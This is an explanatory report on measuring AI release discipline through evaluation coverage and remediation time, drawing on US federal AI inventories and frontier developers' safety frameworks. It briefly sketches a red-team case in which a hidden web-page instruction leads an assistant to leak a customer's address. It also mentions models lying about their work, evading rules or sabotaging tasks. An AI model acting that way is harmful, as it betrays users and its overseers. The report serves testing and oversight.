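# Measuring AI release discipline: pre-deployment evaluation coverage and mean time to remediate critical findings

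## The two metrics and how each is calculated

Evaluation coverage and mean time to remediate (MTTR) describe how carefully an organisation releases artificial intelligence (AI). Evaluation coverage is the percentage of its high-risk and critical AI releases that went through full testing before release. MTTR is the average time the organisation takes to fix known critical problems.

In *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) distinguish a measure, which is any objective number produced by measurement, from a metric, which tracks progress towards a target. They also warn that a single measure may not provide enough data for a decision about risk. This warning applies to both evaluation coverage and mean time to remediate, because each figure depends on several measurement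 choices, so two organisations that behaved identically can report very different results.

### Releases, tests and findings

A release makes an AI model or system available for use, either to the public or to an organisation's own staff. It can be a model or a feature added to a product. For example, Microsoft describes the testing behind Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer for its user, and Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets the company's assistant carry out tasks on websites. People disagree about whether a minor update to either would count as a new release.

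Organisations assign each release a risk tier, usually low, medium, high or critical, which determines the tests it needs. For example, a tool that summarises meeting notes might be rated low and a model that can break into computer networks critical. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, the company uses its central AI Red Team for pre-deployment work on its highest-risk systems and models.

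A pre-deployment evaluation is the set of tests run on a release before anyone puts it to real use. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a misused system could do, such as write working attack code or guide someone through making a pathogen. Safeguard tests check whether protections such as refusals and content filters withstand attempts to get past them. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and look for failures that fixed tests don't cover. Alignment tests check whether the system itself departs from its developers' intentions, for instance by lying about its work or evading a rule. These categories overlap, since red teams often spend most of their time on safeguards.

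Testing produces a list of findings. Suppose a red-teamer hides an instruction in a web page, and a customer-service assistant reads the page, follows the instruction and sends a customer's address to a stranger. The tester records how to reproduce the failure and rates its severity from low to critical, which usually sets the deadline for fixing it. Blocking that one page would be a mitigation, which makes the harm less likely but leaves the weakness in place. Remediation means the weakness is gone and a retest has confirmed it. SecurityBrief reports that Microsoft's RAMPART system converts red-team findings into repeatable tests, so a team can rerun the same attack after the fix.

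### Evaluation coverage

The formula is a plain fraction:

Evaluation coverage = high-risk and critical releases fully evaluated before release ÷ all high-risk and critical releases in the period

For example, an organisation makes 8 high-risk releases in a year. It fully evaluates 6 before release and evaluates a seventh ten days after release. It releases the eighth under a waiver, a recorded decision to release without some or all of the required tests. The organisation can report any of four coverage figures, depending on how it treats the last two releases.

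| Counting rule | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only evaluations finished before release count | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Late evaluations count too | 7 ÷ 8 | 87.5% |
| Waived releases leave the denominator | 6 ÷ 7 | 86% |
| Late evaluations count and waived releases leave | 7 ÷ 7 | 100% |

The strict 75% is the right headline figure because the metric exists to show whether testing came before use. In the late case people used an untested system for ten days, and in the waived case they may still be using one. The late evaluation and the waiver should be reported next to the headline figure, since a late evaluation still turns up findings and a team that obtained a waiver through the proper channel did follow the policy. In ordinary software security, *The CIS Security Metrics* (Center for Internet Security, 2009) similarly lists the percentage of changes with a security review and the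 percentage with a security exception as separate metrics.

The denominator gives more room for error, because it depends on which systems the organisation knows about and how it classifies them. If one team shipped a ninth high-risk system and never registered it, true coverage would be 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, while the dashboard still showed 75%. If someone moved the waived release from the high tier to the medium tier, coverage would rise to 86% with no extra testing. Splitting or merging systems has similar effects. The Center for Internet Security warns that one organisation may count as a single application what another counts as several. Similarly, a model that ships in five versions could be counted as one system or five.

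"Full" can also be read in different ways. Here it means that the organisation completed every test its policy requires for that tier, on the version that ships, and that someone reviewed the results before release. A release with only nine of its ten required tests completed counts as zero, as does one whose developers retrained the model after testing it. An organisation can still easily reach 100% if its policy requires only one short test. Coverage also doesn't depend on test results, so a system that fails badly and ships anyway counts as covered. Its failures appear only in the second metric, if at all.

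With only eight releases, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points. A board that sees only the percentages can't tell that a fall from 87.5% to 75% reflects a single release.

### Mean time to remediate

This metric is an average of durations:

MTTR = total days from clock start to confirmed fix, summed over closed findings ÷ number of closed findings

Suppose an organisation has five critical findings. It closed four of them after 2, 3, 4 and 31 days, and the fifth is still open after 60 days. The four closed findings took 40 days in total, so the mean is 10 days. Their median is 3.5 days. Neither figure includes the fifth finding, which is probably the most important.

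An open finding has no remediation time to average, but its age sets a minimum for the eventual mean. The fifth finding has been open for 60 days, so the mean for all five will be at least (40 + 60) ÷ 5 = 20 days, double the reported 10. If the fix arrives on day 90, the mean will be 26 days. The median will be 4 days however long the last fix takes, so it describes the typical repair well but can hide a critical problem that nobody can fix. A survival curve, which plots the share of findings still open after each number of days, shows both.

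Leaving out open findings also means that a slow repair raises the mean only in the quarter when it is completed. If the four quick repairs fall in one quarter and the fifth, on day 90, is the only repair in the next, the organisation reports 10 days for the quarter in which the fifth finding remained open and 90 days for the quarter in which it fixed that finding.

The mean also depends on when the clock starts and stops. It can start when the weakness first exists, when someone reports it, when the organisation confirms the report or when an engineer picks up the work. If the organisation in the example takes two days to confirm each finding and starts counting only then, the four closed findings take 0, 1, 2 and 29 days, and the mean drops from 10 days to 8 even though nobody has worked any faster. If the organisation keeps the original start but counts mitigation as the end, and the team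 put a temporary filter in place on day 7 of the 31-day repair, the mean falls from 10 days to 4.

The abbreviation MTTR doesn't show these differences because the R has several meanings. *Incident response metrics*, a guide from Rootly, which sells incident-management software, lists four meanings from IT operations and one from security.

| R stands for | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
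| Repair | Repair work begins | The fix is in place and tested |
| Recovery | The failure begins | Users have their service back |
| Resolve | The failure begins | The underlying fault is gone |
| Respond | An alert fires | Someone starts work |
| Remediate or respond (security) | Someone detects the incident | The threat is gone and systems work again |

In Rootly's example, a team ends an outage in 20 minutes by going back to the previous version of the software, then fixes the code the next afternoon. Its time to recovery is 20 minutes, but its time to resolve is more than a day. *Metrics for security testing*, from Amazon Web Services, comes closest to a definition that suits AI findings: the time from the detection of a security issue to its resolution.

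Despite its name, MTTR is not always a mean. The software company GitLab calculates it as a median over the last 30 days. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* defines the interval as the time from the start of customer impact to its mitigation, and counts only incidents with a recorded time of resolution. If nobody entered the start of the impact, the calculation uses the time when staff declared the incident, which tends to be later and so shortens the result. Because GitLab publishes these rules, readers can allow for them, which they can't do when a report gives only a figure such as 25 minutes.

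Record-keeping causes smaller distortions. If a team enters three reports of one weakness as three findings and closes them together, that weakness counts three times in the average. When a fix fails, the team has to decide whether to resume the old clock or start a new one. Rootly's product overwrites an incident's start time when someone reopens it, so subtracting the start time from the resolution time then measures only the period since the reopening. A finding closed on day 3, reopened on day 40 and fixed on day 42 would appear to have taken two days to fix, although the weakness had been there for six weeks.

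Mean time to remediate (MTTR) critical findings includes only those rated critical, so downgrading the slow ones improves the average. An average that combines findings from before and after release gives little information about either, because a month-long repair delays the product before launch but exposes users afterwards. MTTR also depends on how thoroughly the organisation tests. One that tests almost nothing will have few findings and perhaps an excellent average, which is the best reason for reading MTTR together with coverage.

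### Origins in banking and IT operations

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, price assets and estimate losses, and regulators expected them to check these models before use well before the current generation of AI. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Under it, banks were to match the rigour of validation before first use to the risk that the model posed. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions, subject to safeguards such as deadlines for finishing the validation. Each bank was to keep an inventory of its models with the dates of completed and planned validations and any exceptions to policy, and to list separately any variation that warranted its own validation. The guidance set no coverage rate, but such an inventory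 holds nearly everything needed to compute one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version the same day. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation still generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need may justify using a model sooner under added controls. The new text sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

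Mean time to repair comes from engineering, where the average time taken to fix a failed part is a basic measure of how easy a machine is to maintain. IT operations adopted the metric, and its definition has kept changing. According to Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026), DORA, a research programme on software delivery, used mean time to recover from its first study in 2014, then renamed and redefined it in 2023 because the old version mixed failures caused by software changes with outside events such as a data-centre outage. Security teams developed related measures of both coverage and remediation time. *Information Security* (2004), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the percentage of federal computer systems that agencies reported as certified and accredited, and called for more consistent processes behind that figure. In 2009 the Center for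 Internet Security gave formulas for "Security Testing Coverage", which counts mainly tests done after deployment, and for "Mean-Time to Mitigate Vulnerabilities", which runs from detection to mitigation and includes only closed items. The Center acknowledges that the easy repairs may be the ones that get finished, which would bias the average low.

### Standards and published figures for AI

No standard appears to define the two metrics as a pair for AI, and no organisation appears to publish both. The official frameworks are more general. NIST's playbook for AI risk suggests kinds of metrics, such as performance before and after deployment, and advises organisations to document the metrics they considered but did not use. *What Good AI Governance Looks Like and How To Prove It* (Minard and Mellendorf, 2026), an article from the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, reports that ISO/IEC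 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to define their own metrics. The article suggests that boards track measures similar to evaluation coverage, including the percentage of AI systems with a completed risk assessment and the percentage of high-risk systems that undergo bias testing. It gives no formula for time to remediate. It does offer a useful rule of thumb that if every indicator is always green, either the metrics do not work or someone is curating them.

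Companies are more willing to describe their testing in words. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company's pre-deployment review and red teaming covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release in its Phi family of small models. This amounts to claiming 100% coverage for two named groups, without a count of releases or a figure for the rest of the company's high-risk systems. The technology news site DIGIT reported from Microsoft's account of the same year that 77% of the cases that received advice from the company's team for sensitive uses concerned generative AI. This is not a coverage rate, because its denominator includes only cases that reached the team, so a release that never went to review could not lower it.

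## US federal agencies: counting which high-impact AI systems were tested

Microsoft claimed to have reviewed every flagship model but gave no count of releases. US federal agencies, by contrast, list their AI uses each year, identify the ones that carry the most risk and report whether they tested those already in operation before deploying them. Anyone can therefore try to calculate the government's evaluation coverage, though most of the difficulty is in determining the denominator.

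### What agencies have to do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the rules. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, and replaced a 2024 memo from the Biden administration. Under it, a use of AI is high-impact when the output "serves as a principal basis for" a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person signs off on each decision.

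M-25-21 also lists 15 purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a particular use doesn't meet the definition can remove it from the high-impact category by notifying the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can restore it at any time.

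For each high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal and take feedback from users. The testing rule is loose, with no minimum test and no pass mark. Tests have to reflect expected real-world outcomes, and an agency that can't examine the inner workings of a vendor's product may query it and look at the answers, or send the vendor test data and get results back. OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was more specific. It required test conditions to mirror real use as closely as possible and barred an agency from using the AI unless the results showed that it would deliver its benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced.

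Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for both existing and new systems. After that date they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply, with two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular use after deciding, based on a written risk assessment, that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary with the justification.

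### Coverage in the 2025 inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a federal AI "use" as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work, so one product can appear many times. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 102 entries that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot. The guidance gives each use one of four stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Moving into the deployed stage is the closest equivalent to a release.

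The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, and agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's file, agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was established for 45 of the high-impact uses and in progress for 82. They gave no answer for the other 318.

| Denominator | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All high-impact uses | 45 ÷ 445 | 10% |
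| High-impact uses with an answer on testing | 45 ÷ 127 | 35% |
| Deployed high-impact uses, lowest possible number | 45 ÷ 90 | 50% |
| Deployed high-impact uses, rough estimate | 45 ÷ 186 | 24% |

The first two rows are both wrong because they mishandle blank answers. OMB requires answers to the risk management questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so an agency may leave the field blank for a tool still in development. The 10% figure counts that tool as an untested release. The 35% figure drops every blank, including those from agencies that were required to answer. The register's compilers record a blank as "not stated" and never as "no", since an agency that leaves a field empty hasn't denied doing the work.

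Coverage should be measured against the number of deployed high-impact uses. That number can be counted from OMB's file, which records the stage and risk label of each entry, but the register tallies the two separately. It gives 1,040 deployed uses of all kinds. Its four stages add up to 338 fewer than the 3,611 total, so anyone counting would have to decide how to treat entries with no stage. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs alone had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026. If all 45 tested uses were deployed, coverage was therefore between 10% and 50%. The 24% estimate assumes that other agencies had deployed the same share of their high-impact uses as Veterans Affairs (90 of 215), so it rests on one department and could easily be wrong.

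The numerator is probably too high as well. Agencies reported an established independent review for only 37 high-impact uses and an established impact assessment for 37, so at most 37 can have had a full evaluation. The inventory also doesn't record when tests took place. M-25-21 gave agencies a year to catch up on systems they were already running, so an agency could test a tool for the first time in March 2026, after using it since 2023, and truthfully report that testing was established. The strict counting rule would not count that use as covered, because the test came after deployment.

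An answer of "in progress" is hard to interpret without knowing the system's stage of development. Unfinished testing is normal for a tool still in development, but for a deployed one it means the agency started using the AI before it had finished testing it.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, looked at deployed uses separately and found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required risk information. That figure counts missing paperwork across all the risk questions together. A system that the agency had tested thoroughly would still fall into the 85% if nobody had filled in the field on appeals, so the share with established testing could be well above 15%.

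### How a use gets or loses the label

High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. In 2024 the equivalent labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", covered 351 uses, or 16.5%. Much of the fall has more ordinary causes than agencies relabelling uses to avoid the rules.

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, only one of which is high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA said it had begun to include research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the high-impact share of all 2025 entries would be 13.9%. The 2024 share depends on which version of that year's inventory one uses. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported 227 flagged uses among the 1,757 entries in the first release, which was missing several departments. That share is 12.9%, almost the same as in 2025.

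To get around this, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that carried a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a risk label, including some for health-care billing and diagnosis.

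Brookings describes a change from a 2024 label for AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to a 2025 label for AI that is the principal basis for one. The change was smaller than that description suggests, because the 2024 memo already required officials to ask whether an output was "a principal basis" for a decision. The 2025 test kept only this narrower phrase. This could affect a tool that sorts incoming tips for an investigator, since the tool has a large influence on which tips get attention, but the investigator's own reading may be the main basis for what happens next.

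The procedure for removing a label also changed, which may have mattered as much. In 2024, only an agency's chief AI officer could remove a use from a presumed category, and the officer had to document a risk assessment of that system in its setting and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can remove it with a written notice, and OMB receives the determination on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

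The inventory now records these determinations under a separate value for uses presumed high-impact but found not to be. That value applies to 110 uses, none of them among the 445. Adding all 110 back would lower the crude rate from 10% to 8%, and adding only Brookings' 32 downgrades would lower it to 9%. Relabelling therefore changes the government-wide rate much less than the treatment of blanks, which moves it from 10% to 35%.

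A single agency's coverage can depend entirely on how it labels its AI uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, more than any other agency. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that only two are high-impact and that both are still in pre-deployment. The department therefore has no deployed high-impact uses, and its coverage is undefined. In 2024 it had flagged four uses, none of which carries the label now. One of the four was for reports about the safety of migrant children whom the government had released from its care. In the 2024 entry, the AI recommended which reports staff should handle first. A very similar 2025 entry describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The inventory doesn't show whether the department dropped the ranking function, which would make the lower label reasonable, or only the sentence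 describing it, which would make the label wrong.

Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, argued that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover nearly every tool that informs an official, including many that pose little risk, but two people applying it would usually agree on which systems count.

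Which AI systems count as high-impact is still changing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Hiring is one of the uses presumed to be high-impact under M-25-21. If agencies follow the advice, this whole group of uses could drop out of the denominator for testing coverage at once.

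### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around 3 April 2026. Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of all high-impact uses, filled in all nine risk fields for the 90 it has deployed, including tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four deployed uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them. If the department had tested all 90 and none of the four, this change would have raised its coverage from 96% (90 of 94) to 100%.

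Ninety complete entries would make up at least 20% of deployed high-impact uses, whatever the true total, so at most 80% could have missing information. Brookings' figure of more than 85% must therefore come from data that predates the department's update, or from a stricter definition of a complete entry.

Elsewhere the picture was patchier:

- The Department of Energy removed the label from its two deployed high-impact uses, both Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
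- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed it from a records-management system. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses, which had been a pilot. It gave no information about an appeal process for the other two.
- The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. It labelled one use high-impact, a tool that removes personal information, in an inventory that previously had no risk levels.
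- The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, published its inventory late and without risk levels, so nobody outside can calculate a rate for it.
- The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

The departments of Justice and Homeland Security matter most in that last group because together they have 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported before the deadline that some Justice Department agencies had not yet completed the required assessments. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and confirm their identity against a database. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain the delay,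 though agencies had known the deadline for a year.

All of these moves affect coverage in the same way, though their consequences for the public differ a good deal. An agency that has tested 12 of its 20 deployed high-impact uses has 60% coverage. If four untested uses leave the count, coverage rises to 12 ÷ 16, or 75%, without any new tests. Testing those four instead would raise it to 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, so removing them gives three-quarters of the improvement for very little work.

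| How the use leaves the count | Does the AI keep running? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| The agency removes the high-impact label | Yes | A new label, with a reason if the use was in a presumed category |
| The agency retires it or moves it back to pre-deployment | No, if the stage is accurate | A new stage |
| The agency turns it into a pilot | Yes, on a small scale | A new stage |
| The chief AI officer waives testing and the analyst excludes waived uses | Yes | A summary with the justification |
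| The agency gives no answer and the analyst excludes blanks | Unknown | Nothing |

A rollback can be the result the policy is meant to produce. If Veterans Affairs switched off four tools because it found they weren't ready, the deadline worked, and the rise to 100% reflects a real reduction in risk.

Relabelling can also be innocent, since some of the first classifications were probably mistakes, particularly for general office software. Copilot for Microsoft 365 helps people write emails and summarise documents, and it is hard to see how it could be the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. A records-management system is also an odd fit for the high-impact label. NASA told FedScoop that it first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and concluded that they didn't meet the criteria. An organisation that labels cautiously at first and corrects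 itself later will have more downgrades than upgrades.

When an agency changes a label in the week the requirements begin to apply, an honest correction looks the same as an evasion. To tell them apart, outsiders need the reason for the change and the old label. The old label can be hard to find. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, but the files now on the page date from April and May, so a reader needs a saved copy of the earlier files to see what changed.

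Agencies have hardly used waivers, the route that leaves the clearest record. Seventeen of the 20 agency compliance plans reviewed in FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* covered waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had one in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It waives the independent review requirement, which didn't apply to the tool because the department doesn't classify it as high-impact.

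Waivers may be so rare because they require more steps than removing a label. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a personal decision by the chief AI officer, a report to OMB and a new certification every year, while removing a label requires one written notice. Extensions, which the 2024 memo allowed for up to a year, were apparently more common. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reported that OMB granted them for 206 uses. M-25-21 has no equivalent, so an agency that needs more time has to seek a waiver, stop the use or find a reason the requirements don't apply.

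### Who checks the answers

Agencies report on their own systems in the inventory. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails in place. However, NASA's updated inventory showed that its monitoring protocols were unfinished and that the independent review had not been completed. The contradiction was visible only because NASA had filled in those fields.

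Earlier inventories had errors as well as missing answers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the lists of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two lists included entries that the agencies later decided weren't AI. The 2025 inventory has more detailed questions, but Brookings still found offices that were unsure what to report. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and agencies withheld the details of 24 uses.

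Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FEDagent that it is extremely difficult to find out who is auditing or stress-testing the Justice Department's systems. M-25-21 requires each impact assessment to have an independent reviewer, who must have had no part in developing the system but works for the same agency.

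## Frontier AI developers: what counts as a release and as a full evaluation

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly write their own testing rules, whereas US federal agencies test high-impact AI under rules that OMB wrote. Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it manages the most severe risks. The developer decides which releases need a full evaluation, what the tests are and who approves the result. Any calculation of a developer's evaluation coverage has to start from its framework.

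### What triggers an evaluation

Anthropic publishes a system card with each Claude release, describing the tests run on that model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, it also publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, a new public model needs its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Before the policy was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic had to make a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in training efficiency, or after six months of improvements to an existing model.

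The policy requires capability and alignment evaluations for every model in a risk report but doesn't name the tests. System cards show which tests Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, hacking and ordinary misuse. It also cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

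Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, approve each risk report and the release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards during development. The framework applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model meant for outside use,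 and it can include an older model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for example by letting customers retrain it. OpenAI runs automated tests first, followed by closer work such as expert red teaming where needed.

The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, so anyone claiming to have completed every required test should state which document they mean.

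Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one. In the first version, from May 2024, it aimed to repeat them after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training on a finished model. The September 2025 version leaves the timing more to the company's judgement. Before publicly launching a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

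The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

None of the three frameworks lists every test that a particular release must pass, so outsiders can't check whether an evaluation was full. If one of these companies reported 100% coverage, it would mean that the company had done the testing it considered sufficient.

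### Disputed and late evaluations

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, then head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the card would follow when the model became generally available, and that Google had already done safety testing and red teaming. However, within days the company had opened the model to users of its free app, so calling the release experimental did not mean that few people could use it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The company replied that it was meeting those commitments.

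If Google finished its tests before 25 March, as Doshi's account implies, Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as covered, because the formula doesn't include the safety report's publication date. But for three weeks nobody outside Google could check whether the tests had been finished in time. A second figure, the share of releases with a safety report on the day of release, would have shown the delay.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wasn't a frontier model, so it wouldn't have a separate card. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3, which OpenAI had already evaluated. This is a reasonable argument for running fewer dangerous-capability tests but a weaker one for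 publishing nothing, because a less capable model can still be easier to manipulate or more likely to deceive its users.

The classification also removes GPT-4.1 from any coverage rate for frontier models, much as relabelling removed uses from the federal count. A waiver would have left an exception that could be counted.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was about how to interpret the framework. OpenAI treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that under the framework this classification required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. The group alleged that this also broke a California law. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply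 only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had been through its full testing process, and that neither proxy tests, which measure related skills, nor its experts' judgement had indicated that the model had this ability.

Both sides could therefore agree that OpenAI had tested the model but disagree about whether it had followed the policy. Evaluation coverage would not resolve this disagreement, because it doesn't measure whether the company put the right safeguards in place after the tests. The case also shows why the policy has to be clear before release, since a company that interprets an ambiguous requirement after seeing the test results can choose a reading that its model meets.

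In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit its policy then set (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and it extended the limit to six months. The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

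The three-day delay probably mattered less than the missing techniques, which could have made a model look less capable than it was, but the delay is easier to measure. The new interval also changed how the same behaviour is scored, since an evaluation three days late under the old rule would be almost three months early under the new one. Anyone comparing coverage before and after October 2024 would need to apply one interval to both periods.

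### Counting Anthropic's releases, September to November 2026

Anthropic launched seven named models in these three months.

| Date | Named models | How Anthropic described them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Its latest and most capable model, in two configurations |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | The new leading model |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5 |
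| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | A small model for high-volume work |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Models for the hardest technical challenges |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The 5.1 pair has the same arrangement. Counting each pair once reduces the seven named models to five underlying ones.

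Counting frontier models requires judging which models Anthropic puts in that class. Going by its descriptions, the class would include three models: the two behind the Fable and Mythos pairs, and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic says it publishes a system card each time it releases a model. If it did so for these releases, and each card reflects a full evaluation, coverage is 100% under all three rules (7 of 7, 5 of 5 and 3 of 3). The choice of rule matters only when an evaluation is missing or incomplete. The table below shows two hypothetical cases where Anthropic failed to complete a required test on one underlying model.

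| Counting rule | Releases | Gap in Haiku 5.5 | Gap in the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every named model | 7 | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% |
| Every new underlying model | 5 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| Only frontier models | 3 | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |

The frontier rule leaves out Haiku 5.5 and so hides its gap. That may be acceptable if Haiku is low-risk. The rule also leaves out Sonnet 5.5, which would be harder to defend. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Sonnet 5.5's cybersecurity capabilities are comparable to those of Opus 5, so the company launched it with safeguards like those on its most capable models. A cheap model can therefore belong in the high-risk tier even if it is only the developer's second-best.

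Fable and Mythos count as one release for some tests and two for others. Both have the same ability to find software flaws or plan a laboratory procedure, so one set of dangerous-capability tests can cover both. Safeguard tests can't be shared, because Fable blocks requests that Mythos answers. The September system card roughly follows this division. Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk and general harmlessness on Mythos 5.1, and reported separately on how Fable 5.1's filters behaved and whether anyone had found a critical bypass.

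Counting them as two releases is more accurate, because people use a model together with its safeguards and the two groups of users differ. Shared tests need to run only once, but each release should count as covered only when its own safeguard tests are also complete. If Anthropic had tested everything except Fable's filters, coverage would fall to 6 of 7 by named model but might still be 5 of 5 by underlying model.

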